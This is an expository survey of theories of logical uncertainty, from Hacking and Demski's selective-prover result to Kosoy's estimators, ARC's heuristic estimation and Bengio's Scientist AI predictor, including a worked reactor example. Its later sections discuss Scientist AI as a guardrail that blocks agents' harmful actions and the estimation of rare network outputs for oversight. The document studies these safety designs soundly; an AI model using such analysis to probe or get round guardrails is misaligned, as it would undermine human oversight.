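Hacking's 1967 proposal relaxes the probability axioms by changing what counts as possible. A possibility stays open for a person until that person knows it is false, and someone can know the premises of an argument without knowing its conclusion. Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) develops a related idea for arithmetic. His probabilities apply to a limited collection of sentences and must respect only the logical relations that limited deductive resources can establish. Pettigrew's *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021) builds on Hacking and adds an account of how to change one's beliefs after learning a logical fact.

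A person who has done no calculation about a remote digit of pi has ten open possibilities and may give each of them 10%. If a partial calculation shows that the digit is even, five possibilities are ruled out and the other five rise to 20%. The person's probabilities obey the usual axioms at both stages, if "possible" means "not yet ruled out by this person". A bookmaker who has done no more reasoning than the person cannot make a Dutch book against them.

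This approach applies to a single question, without waiting for a long run. It also allows a simple answer to Savage's question about the cost of thinking. Suppose a ticket costs 5 cents and pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. Someone who buys it without calculating gains 5 cents on average. Someone who calculates the digit first buys the ticket only if it will win, so they have a 10% chance of gaining 95 cents, or 9.5 cents on average. The calculation is therefore worth 4.5 cents, and if it would cost more than that, the person should buy the ticket without calculating.

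The weakness is that all these figures depend on the starting 10%, which the axioms allow but don't require. Limiting the range of sentences makes the probabilities easier to compute, but it can also remove the questions people care about. Mercier and colleagues consider limiting probabilities to a fragment of arithmetic and find that the probabilities could be computable only for sentences whose quantifiers have explicit bounds, a restriction they call "draconian". It would exclude Goldbach's conjecture, but not the claim that the conjecture holds up to a trillion.

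### Bayesian updating on proofs

*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* cites a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that mathematicians update their beliefs in a broadly Bayesian way, but does not specify a mechanism. The obvious one is to assign a probability to every combination of truth values, remove the combinations that each new theorem rules out, and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

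This can go wrong in simple cases. Let A be the claim that a certain large number is divisible by 3, and B the claim that the sum of its digits is divisible by 3. A reasoner who sees no connection might give each claim a probability of 1/3 and treat them as independent. The probability that both are true is then 1/9, and the probability that neither is true is 4/9. If the reasoner then sees a proof that A is true exactly when B is, only these two combinations remain. Scaling their probabilities up to sum to 1 lowers the probability of A from 1/3 to 1/5, even though the proof contains no evidence against A.

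Demski proved in 2016, in *All Mathematicians Are Trollable*, that no computable prior avoids the general problem. A prover who presents only true theorems, but chooses which ones, can make a reasoner with such a prior raise and lower its belief in an undecidable sentence forever. The argument uses the same result as the proof that no program can complete arithmetic. A defender can still reply that the reasoner should have allowed for a possible connection between the claims, but this does not remove the general problem.

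1. Let A be a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Some sentence B follows from A in the theory even though the reasoner gives B a probability of at most 1/2, conditional on A. Otherwise the reasoner's probabilities would always be above 1/2 for what follows from A and below 1/2 for what contradicts it. A program could then separate the two kinds of sentence, which Rosser's argument rules out.
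2. The prover shows the reasoner a proof that A implies B. This removes the cases in which A is true and B is false, which make up at least half of A's probability. The odds on A therefore fall by at least half.
3. The prover repeats this with new sentences. If A starts at 50%, its probability falls to at most 33%, then 20%, 11% and 6%.
4. The prover then does the same with "not A", which pushes the probability of A back up.

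Demski also showed that conditioning on a sentence's provability instead of on the sentence itself doesn't help. A logical inductor avoids this problem because its prices converge no matter what order the deductive process lists the theorems in.

Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that resists the selective prover, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Like Demski's earlier prior, it draws a series of sentences at random from a fixed distribution, but it skips a sentence only if simple propositional logic shows that the sentence contradicts earlier ones. When a sentence is proved, the reasoner conditions on that sentence having come next in the series.

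Suppose the distribution gives A and "not A" 1% each. As long as the sentences drawn so far rule out neither, each has at least a 1% chance of being drawn next, so the probability of A stays between 1% and 99% whichever theorems the prover chooses. Demski reports that the reasoner's beliefs also converge to coherent probabilities. This shows that Bayesian updating can work for logical facts if the reasoner conditions on the right event. But nothing in the construction ensures that the reasoner learns that about a tenth of the digits of pi are 7s, so it lacks the guarantees about patterns that make logical induction interesting.

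### The best efficient guess on average

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet on a car's licence plate, 7614829. A friend claims that the number is composite and offers you odds of 10 to 1. You cannot factor the number in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. By the same reasoning as in Yuan's example of a number near 10^100, the probability that it is prime is about 22%. At those odds, a $1 bet gains about $1.42 on average, so you accept. (You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

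The 22% makes sense because the number belongs to a group: about 22% of the numbers that pass the same checks are prime. Kosoy therefore starts with a probability distribution over questions. For each k, which roughly measures the size of the questions, there is a distribution over yes-or-no questions x. Write t(x) for the true answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P that runs in time polynomial in k is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

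average of (P(x) − t(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − t(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and so on for every power. (Kosoy also considers less strict allowances.)

The squared error is smallest when the estimator gives the true proportion. If 22% of the numbers in a group are prime and no efficient method can tell which, an estimator that gives 22% has an average squared error of about 0.17. The error is 0.22 for an estimator that gives 0% and 0.25 for one that gives 50%.

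The licence plate illustrates the limits of mental arithmetic. Computers can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would be nearly certain of the answer. Cryptography provides better examples of uncertainty under a polynomial time limit. Some functions are easy to compute but apparently very hard to reverse. If any really are that hard to reverse, there are yes-or-no questions about their inputs that no efficient program can answer noticeably better than by guessing, and Kosoy proves that always answering 50% is then optimal.

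#### Results that resemble probability theory

Optimal estimators have many of the properties of ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions, they are calibrated when k is large. Their estimates for two mutually exclusive claims can be added to get an estimate for "one or the other", and a similar rule lets the estimates of independent claims be multiplied. If an optimal estimator exists, it is essentially unique, in the sense that any two may disagree on a few questions but their average squared difference tends to 0. Two logical inductors, in contrast, can disagree forever about a sentence that the theory leaves open.

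Kosoy also offers an answer to the problem of conditioning on false statements, which logical induction leaves unsolved. When a condition is false for a particular question but this is hard to detect, the estimator may still give the condition a reasonably high probability. Kosoy proves that the conditional probabilities are then well defined, up to a small average difference. There is therefore a definite approximate answer to what would follow if the condition were true, as long as an efficient reasoner can't tell that it is false.

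#### When an optimal estimator exists

An estimator can learn from questions it produces itself, if it can efficiently generate them together with their answers. For example, a program can pick two large primes and multiply them to generate the question of whether the second-to-last digit of the product's smaller prime factor is even. The program can read the answer off the smaller prime, but anyone who sees only the product may have to factor it. Kosoy's estimator generates a sample of such questions and runs every program up to a certain length on them, with a time limit. It then picks the program with the smallest squared error on the sample and runs it on the question it has to answer. This needs no deductive process, and nobody has to settle the question itself.

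For other questions, there may be no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one question for each k, such as whether the 2^k-th binary digit of pi is a 1, and no efficient program can compute these digits. When the digit is a 1, an estimator that always answers "yes" has a smaller error than one that answers 50%, and when the digit is a 0, so does one that always answers "no". The definition compares errors separately for each k, so an optimal estimator would have to match whichever of these is right for each k, which no efficient program can do. Logical induction handles this example well because its criterion is whether a trader can profit over many days.

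Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist for every distribution of questions if they can use a short string of advice for each size of question. The advice can contain the best short program for that size, but finding this program may take an enormous amount of computation or be impossible.

Kosoy deliberately starts with questions that can be settled in a known amount of time. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime ends when someone tests the number. Nobody knows how long a bet would last on whether any odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. A proof would settle it only for people who fully trust the axioms. Kosoy doubts that probabilities for such statements have a clear meaning, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in its language.

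Kosoy's later work on forecasting with incomplete models (2017) concerns predictors whose hypotheses describe only part of what they observe. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second bit in a sequence equals the bit before it, and leave the other bits unspecified, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every bit. Kosoy describes a forecaster that uses a countable list of incomplete hypotheses and whose forecasts come to agree with each one that is true. It can learn the rule for every second bit even if the remaining bits follow a pattern that none of its hypotheses can describe.

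### Estimates from explicit arguments

Mathematicians can often estimate a quantity with a short argument long before anyone can prove its value. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether a program could assess such arguments as a proof checker assesses proofs. These arguments usually rely on the presumption of independence, in which someone who knows the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related multiplies them to estimate the probability that both occur, then revises the estimate if a connection is found.

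The density of primes gives an estimate of how many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) begin between 10,000 and 10,100. A number of this size is prime with probability 1/ln(10,000), or about 0.109. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 0.0118, so the expected number of pairs among 100 candidates is about 1.2.

But the two events are related, because if x is odd, so is x + 2. Both numbers are odd half the time, while the presumption of independence gives 1/4, so correcting for this doubles the estimate. In one case out of three, neither number is divisible by 3, while the presumption gives 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so this correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime also lowers the estimate, but by less.

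| Connection taken into account | Correction | Expected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.18 |
| Both numbers are odd or both are even | 2 | 2.36 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 1.77 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 1.66 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.94 | 1.56 |

There are in fact four pairs, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs occurred independently at the estimated rate, the chance of four or more would be about 7%, so the count is a little surprising but no reason to reject the argument.

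Christiano and colleagues distinguish this kind of chance variation from the risk that the argument has missed something. The same reasoning also predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1, are both prime. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 did not include the chance that someone would notice this, so a reader has to judge separately how likely a better argument is to overturn such an estimate.

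#### What a heuristic estimator should do

A heuristic estimator, in the sense of Christiano and colleagues, is an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have:

- It should give the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates.
- It should respect proofs, so that a proof that a quantity is at least 0 keeps the estimate from being negative.
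- Irrelevant arguments should make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments should make no difference either.
- It should presume independence where no argument suggests a connection.

They know of no estimator that has all six. One simple candidate, the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved, gives inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), a total of 2. But exactly one of these products is 1 and the rest are 0, so they must add up to 1. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each, and these estimates do add up to 1.

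A valid argument could make even an ideal estimator less accurate. Suppose three unknown quantities are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who selects arguments to mislead can usually find some that do this, so heuristic estimation does not remove the problem of the selective prover.

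Christiano and colleagues contrast their heuristic estimators with logical inductors. A logical inductor given the argument about twin primes would raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture only after learning from experience that arguments of this kind make good predictions. A heuristic estimator should give weight to the argument at once, because of its content.

#### Errors one cannot predict

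Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They use the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value of 78. Before it sees the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90, since otherwise it should already have changed its mind. In general,

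G(G(Y given more arguments) given fewer arguments) = G(Y given fewer arguments),

where G is the estimator and Y the quantity. A logical inductor's trust in its later prices is similar, but holds only in the long run.

This condition is hard to use in the search for a good estimator, because a program could satisfy it by recognising questions about its own estimates and treating them as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also try an external test, which requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. For the expected product of several related normal variables, they prove that computing a linear estimator that passes this test is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. For the permanent of a matrix, an estimator that passes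 sometimes gives negative answers for quantities that must be positive. They conclude that the external test is unlikely to be the right way to state the principle.

#### Competing with random samples

The Alignment Research Center, where much of this work took place, has since adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes work from 2025 on estimating a neural network's average output without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. The center's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, given a suitable short explanation of the network's structure, such an estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling in about the same time. With time for 10,000 runs of the network, for example, the estimator's average squared error should be at most 1/10,000 of the variance of the network's output.

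Using a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a warning goes off only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The warning then has a probability of 10^-18. Estimating this directly would take about 10^18 random samples, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about 3 million.

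Refusing to generalise from examples also has a drawback. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a function's average output is 0, but the estimator checks 100 of about a million possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The center's estimator should give about 0.0001, because it has counted the 100 ones and has no reason to change its estimate for the other inputs. If the function always outputs 1, this estimate is very bad until someone provides an explanation. The center believes a short explanation exists in such cases, but this is a conjecture. It also has no formal definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning it requires.

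*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for simple networks with random weights. Once the weights are fixed, the network's average output over a given distribution of inputs is a definite number, so any uncertainty about it is logical. The algorithm starts from the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes it, tracking means, correlations and, for more precision, higher-order statistics called cumulants.

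For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomial functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a more standard function, the algorithm did better than sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs.

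This gives heuristic estimation a practical result that logical induction lacks, but only for random weights. Trained networks have structure that the algorithm may miss. The Alignment Research Center's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, acknowledges that its researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires finding and using such structure. It adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

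### Judging beliefs by the rewards they earn

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that, in each round, chooses one of a set of options, estimates that option's reward (between 0 and 1), and then receives the actual reward. It never learns the rewards the other options would have given.

The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

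1. It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of its estimates minus its rewards must have a limit of at most 0, or, if it has no limit, eventually stay below any positive number.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if these tests show that it breaks its promises, with a total shortfall that grows without limit.

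Both conditions are needed. An agent that always expected a reward of 0 would never overestimate, however badly it chose. The second condition requires the agent to raise its estimates when following a hypothesis reliably earns more, and the first then requires it to earn what it expects.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. In round t, the agent chooses between a ticket that pays the value of that digit and a sure payment, say 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the ticket pays 0.5 on average when the agent tests this hypothesis. This is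 more than promised, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and so on. The agent therefore comes to expect about 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones. To earn that, it must take the ticket in nearly all odd rounds and the sure payment in nearly all even ones.

The theory also covers choices that depend on predictions of the agent itself. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its own program would know which option it was about to choose and see that the other was better, but switching would contradict what it knew. A boundedly rational agent learns from experience that the second option gives 0 when chosen, and settles on the first. Oesterheld and colleagues use the same approach to study games in which agents reason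 about each other.

Like logical induction, this theory concerns the long run. According to the paper, no theory can in practice give us the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and an agent that will learn to bet 50-50 on digits of pi need not do so from the start. The theory's agents care only about the reward in the current round, so it doesn't cover sacrifices now for better options later.

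### How the accounts compare

The table compares what each account offers after a finite time, what information it needs about past answers, and whether a program can carry it out.

| Account | After a finite time | Feedback needed | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | No guarantee from the criterion | A growing list of proved statements | Computable, but extremely slow |
| Weakened axioms | Beliefs fit the logical relations noticed so far | None | Practical for small sets of sentences |
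| Eisenstat's prior | Fixed limits on belief in each unsettled sentence | Proofs, in any order | Computable |
| Optimal estimators | No guarantee for a given size of question, but users can measure errors on a sample | Sample questions with answers, or advice | Depends on the questions |
| Heuristic estimators | An estimate based on stated arguments, usually without an error bound | None in principle | No general method known, but fast ones exist for special cases |
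| Bounded inductive rationality | No guarantee | The reward of each chosen option | Agents with limited computing time can meet the criterion |

The accounts that need no feedback are the most useful to an engineer who asks only once whether a control program can open a valve at the wrong time. A heuristic argument about the program's structure could give an estimate today, and calculating the value of thinking could show whether another day of checking is worthwhile. Both can fail without warning, because the heuristic argument may miss a connection between two parts of the program, and the value of further checking depends on a starting probability that the engineer has to supply.

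Feedback protects against such mistakes by exposing a method that keeps failing, but it has to come from similar questions. Kosoy's approach would suit the engineer if someone could generate many similar control programs whose behaviour was known in advance. It would give the best efficient estimate for programs of that kind, which may still be wrong for the engineer's program.

None of the general theories gives the engineer a reliable estimate of how long to compute. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes logical induction for providing no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Kosoy's definition limits computing time to a polynomial but doesn't specify which one. Wu and colleagues come closest, because they relate running time to error, but only for one narrow family of calculations.

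The accounts can also be combined. Christiano and colleagues expect a logical inductor to eventually learn to trust heuristic arguments that have predicted well. A predictor could therefore base its first estimates on such arguments and use its record on settled questions to decide how much to trust them.

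## How should a scientific predictor answer when its theories already settle the question?

A scientific predictor weighs theories by how well they explain past observations, and uses them to predict new observations. Both steps depend on what the theories imply, which the predictor may not have finished working out. An open mathematical question can therefore affect its answer through both what a theory predicts and how strongly the past data support it.

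*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor of this kind, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions. Unlike an AI agent, it is not meant to pursue goals in the world. It could help scientists with research, or serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

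Yoshua Bengio and a partly different team give a more formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor, Q, takes a question y and a context x and returns a probability. That probability, Q(y | x), should approximate P_n(y | x), the ideal Bayesian answer given a prior P_0 and a fixed dataset of n observations. The training objective, J, is zero only when Q equals P_n, so further training is meant to bring Q closer to one fixed set of answers. Training must not reward Q for the effects its answers have on the world.

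### Evidence that is older than the theory

For a question about harm, the usual Bayesian calculation is

P(harm | data) = the sum, over all theories T, of P(T | data) × P(harm | T).

Here P(harm | T) is the probability of harm that theory T predicts, and P(T | data) depends on how probable T makes the past data. Each may take a long calculation to work out.

Philosophers of science know the difficulty with P(T | data) as the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. The standard example is the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, which general relativity explained in 1915. According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), Einstein already knew of it in 1907. Call the fact e and the theory T. Since Einstein was already certain of e, both P(e) and P(e | T) were 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

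P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T).

On this calculation, Mercury's orbit should not have made Einstein any more confident. Glymour thought this absurd, since scientists often argue from old evidence. Newton, for example, argued for universal gravitation from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had published decades earlier.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), traces the problem to logical omniscience. Einstein became more confident in his theory when he discovered that it implied the already known advance of Mercury's perihelion. A logically omniscient reasoner could never make such a discovery, because it would already know everything the theory implies. Garber concludes that an account of how people learn from observation is incomplete unless it also explains how they learn logical facts. He thinks that not knowing the smallest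 prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber considers two ways a reasoner could learn that a hypothesis h implies evidence e. In the first, the reasoner sets P(e | h) to 1 and adjusts its other probabilities until they are coherent again. Garber rejects this because the adjustment could raise the probability of h, lower it or leave it unchanged. It also doesn't help with old evidence, since P(e | h) is already 1 when e is known.

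Garber prefers to treat "h implies e" as a separate statement with its own probability, and to update on it by Bayes' theorem like any other discovery. Coherence then concerns only how whole statements combine, so it does not force the probability of "h implies e" to be 0 or 1. He adds the rule that anyone certain of both h and "h implies e" must also be certain of e. He proves that a reasoner can follow this rule and still be uncertain about practically every implication.

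Suppose a scientist already knows e and gives h a probability of 30%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that h implies e if h is true, and a 20% chance if h is false. The total probability of the implication is 24% + 14% = 38%, so a proof of it raises her confidence in h to 24/38, or about 63%. But coherence does not require the 80% to be higher than the 20%, and if the two were equal, the proof would not change her confidence.

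Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem, and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a solution. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) defends the ordinary Bayesian view using the example of a lottery that John won. If John held one of a million tickets in a fair lottery, his chance of winning was one in a million, even though we now know he won. Likewise, P(e | T) should measure how strongly the theory led one to expect e, whether or not e is already known. On this view, Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for general relativity. The paper warns, however, that scientists may fit a theory to old evidence and then overestimate how probable the theory made that evidence.

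Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, defended Garber's approach in 2015 by extending it to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or under-motivated.

The ordinary Bayesian reply suits Scientist AI, because the prior P_0 comes before the whole dataset and every observation counts, however old. But the reply assumes that someone can calculate P(e | T). For Mercury, Einstein had to do the calculation himself. A predictor that has not done it needs a probability for the result of the calculation, which is the kind of probability Garber wanted to allow.

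### Two theories and an unproved lemma

Suppose engineers want to run a chemical reactor at a higher pressure than before, and ask a predictor whether the reactor will explode. Two theories of the reaction, T1 and T2, each have a prior probability of 50%. A lemma L about T1's equations is still open, and the predictor gives it a 50% chance of being true. L is a mathematical claim, so its truth does not depend on which theory is right.

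If L is true, T1 assigns a probability of 90% to the data from past runs and 80% to an explosion. If L is false, it assigns them 10% and 0%. T2 assigns them 50% and 10% whether or not L is true. Given the theory and whether L is true, the data and the explosion are independent.

The predictor might average over L separately in each part of the calculation. T1 then gives the data an average probability of 50%, the same as T2, so the theories stay at 50% each. T1 gives an explosion an average probability of 40% and T2 gives it 10%, so the predictor answers 25%.

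This is wrong, because L is either true in both parts of the calculation or false in both. The correct calculation treats each combination of theory and lemma as a separate case:

| Theory | L | Before the data | Probability of the data | After the data | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | True | 25% | 90% | 45% | 80% |
| T1 | False | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| T2 | True | 25% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
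| T2 | False | 25% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The probability of an explosion is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 41%. The reactor measurements leave the theories at 50% each, but they are evidence for the mathematical statement L and raise its probability from 50% to 70%. This is because, if T1 is right, the past runs would have been very surprising unless L were true.

The usual formula uses P(harm | T), which assumes that the past data add nothing once the theory is fixed. This is correct for a logically omniscient reasoner, but while L is open, the data are also evidence about what T1 implies. The probability of an explosion is 72% given T1 and the data, compared with 40% given T1 alone.

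The probability of an explosion rises to 55% if someone proves L and falls to about 8% if someone refutes it. A proof also raises the probability of T1 from 50% to 64%, and a refutation lowers it to 17%, although nobody has made a new measurement. Old evidence can support a theory in this way. The data make L more probable under T1 (90%) than under T2 (50%), which is the kind of difference Garber's approach requires.

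The correct answer, 41%, also equals the average of the predictor's possible later answers (0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 8.3%). The answer of 25% fails this check even if the predictor ignores the evidence about L and keeps L at 50%, because the average later answer is then about 32%. A predictor that answered 25% could work out in advance that settling L would, on average, raise its estimate of the danger.

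The mistake could change a decision. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. Suppose the engineers use the same kind of rule and forbid any change that multiplies the odds of an explosion by ten or more. The probability of an explosion is 5% if they leave the pressure alone. If they estimate 25% at the higher pressure, the odds are about 6 times as high and the rule permits the change, but if they estimate 41%, the odds are about 13 times as high and the rule forbids it.

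A system could easily make this mistake if one part scored theories against past data, another part made predictions, and each averaged over the open questions separately. Bengio's designs do not require this division, since P_n is a single distribution over all statements. But calculating every combination of answers soon becomes impractical, since 20 open lemmas give each theory about a million cases.

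### Proof sketches as hidden variables

Scientist AI handles large numbers of cases by sampling. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that may be relevant to a question. Q estimates their probabilities, and the system repeatedly draws truth values using these estimates and averages the resulting answers. In the reactor example, the Explainer might propose "T1 is correct" and "L is true". In 1,000 draws from the correct distribution, both would be true about 450 times. If the Explainer never proposed L, Q would have to estimate L's effects without representing it explicitly, and might give the 25% answer.

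*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests that a proof sketch can work in the same way. Suppose a conjecture follows from two steps. Q gives the first step a 90% chance of being correct, and the second 80% if the first is correct, so the whole sketch has a 72% chance of being correct. If Q gives the conjecture a 40% chance of being true when the sketch fails, its total probability is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.4, or about 83%. Without the sketch, Q might have given it 60%. Like the heuristic estimators of Christiano and colleagues, this method uses an argument before anyone has completed a proof.

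The sketch is only as reliable as Q's judgment of its steps. Suppose a sketch has ten independent steps and Q gives each a 99% probability, but such steps are correct only 90% of the time. Q then gives the whole sketch about 90%, while such sketches are correct about 35% of the time. The 2026 paper describes the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. The training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities, but consistent probabilities can still be too high.

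The dataset records proven statements and the outputs of executed programs as facts, which provide some direct information about mathematics. It records most other text as communication acts, for example that a certain author claimed in a certain year to have proved a theorem. The theorem itself remains a hidden variable, whose probability Q has to estimate. This prevents a widely repeated false proof from entering the dataset as a fact, but it leaves most open mathematical questions without a direct training signal.

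### Is the ideal answer logically omniscient?

If P_n is logically omniscient, the ideal answer in the reactor example is 55% or 8%, depending on whether L is true, and 41% is an approximation that more computation should improve. If P_n is uncertain about L, 41% may already be the ideal answer.

Much of the 2026 paper suggests that P_n is omniscient. P_n may be 0 or 1 for program outputs, proven theorems, contradictions and other deductive consequences of the data. A statement counts as deducible from an event if the prior, conditioned on that event, gives it a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Checking this can take a lot of computation, so the paper does not assume that Q can recognise deducible statements. It attributes Q's uncertainty about them to limited computing resources.

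However, the formal definitions do not guarantee omniscience. Every basic statement, whether in ordinary language, mathematics or code, has its own true-or-false variable, and queries combine these variables using "and" and "not". A causal model is a program that determines each variable from other variables and random noise. A possible world assigns every variable a value, subject to the equations of the causal models that hold in that world. "A and not A" is therefore false in every world, but no rule prevents "7 × 8 = 57" from being true in some worlds.

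In a note on causal models, the paper acknowledges that its formalism does not handle logical constraints natively. Its example is an object's mass in kilograms and in pounds. Either figure can be calculated from the other, but a causal model has to treat one as the cause of the other, and the data cannot show which direction is right. Bengio's team expects to eventually need a formalism that handles constraints better.

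The paper also requires every causal model to have a positive prior probability, which makes strict omniscience hard to achieve. If one of these models fits all the data but leaves the truth of a theorem to chance, P_n gives that theorem a probability below 1, unless other records in the dataset rule out its being false.

P_n could still learn a lot of mathematics from examples. Suppose one causal model calculates the last digits of products correctly, while in another a coin toss determines whether each claim about a last digit is true. Each correct record halves the odds on the coin-toss model against the correct one. After 20 records, the odds have fallen by a factor of about a million, and P_n relies almost entirely on the correct model, even for products that nobody has recorded. It has learned multiplication as it would learn a law of physics, and remains very slightly uncertain.

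This approach resembles Garber's, but on a much larger scale. Garber distinguished between a "scientific robot", whose language covers all of science, and a small calculator that covers only the statements relevant to one problem. He thought the robot would have to be logically omniscient and recommended the calculator, in which "h implies e" can be a simple unit with any probability. Scientist AI is meant to have the robot's scope, but its basic statements are separate units like the calculator's.

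Both answers to the question of omniscience cause difficulties. If P_n is coherent over all of Peano arithmetic, no program can compute it for every sentence. The 2026 paper avoids a direct contradiction by limiting the length of queries. A finite vocabulary then allows only finitely many queries, so a table of all the right answers exists and Q could in principle converge to it, but this doesn't provide a method for finding the table. The paper assumes without proof that Q converges to P_n, meaning that the share of users' queries on which they differ noticeably tends to 0. It doesn't specify how much computation this requires.

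If P_n is uncertain about L, more computation brings Q only to 41%. To reach 55%, someone has to prove L and add the proof to the dataset. The paper states that training approaches P_n through more computation, not more data, but this distinction does not hold if completed calculations count as data. P_n might also be vulnerable to a prover who presents only true theorems but chooses them selectively, as in Demski's result about Bayesian updating on proofs.

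The design may offer a defence against this, because P_n takes into account both that a statement is true and that it became the nth record. Eisenstat's prior resists the selective prover by conditioning on a similar event. But the paper does not discuss this defence, and it leaves deliberate manipulation of the dataset out of scope.

### Caution without knowledge

Epistemic caution is the property that Q is rarely confident where P_n is not. The 2026 paper defines it using a number ρ between 0 and 1. Q fails on a query if

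Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P_n > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, for example, Q fails if it assigns a probability above 95% where P_n assigns one below 90%, or a probability below 5% where P_n assigns one above 10%. Q is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of users' queries on which it fails tends to 0 as training continues.

Suppose P_n is omniscient, so it assigns probability 1 to every true mathematical claim and 0 to every false one. Caution then rules out confident errors, but a predictor that answers 50% to everything, even 7 × 8 = 56, still counts as cautious for every ρ.

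The definition can also favour this useless predictor over a sensible one. Take claims that various remote digits of pi are a 7, and suppose 10% of them are true. The table compares four ways to answer:

| Answer | Failures at ρ = 0.1 | Failures at ρ = 0.5 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Always 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Always 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.098 |
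| The correct answer, 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

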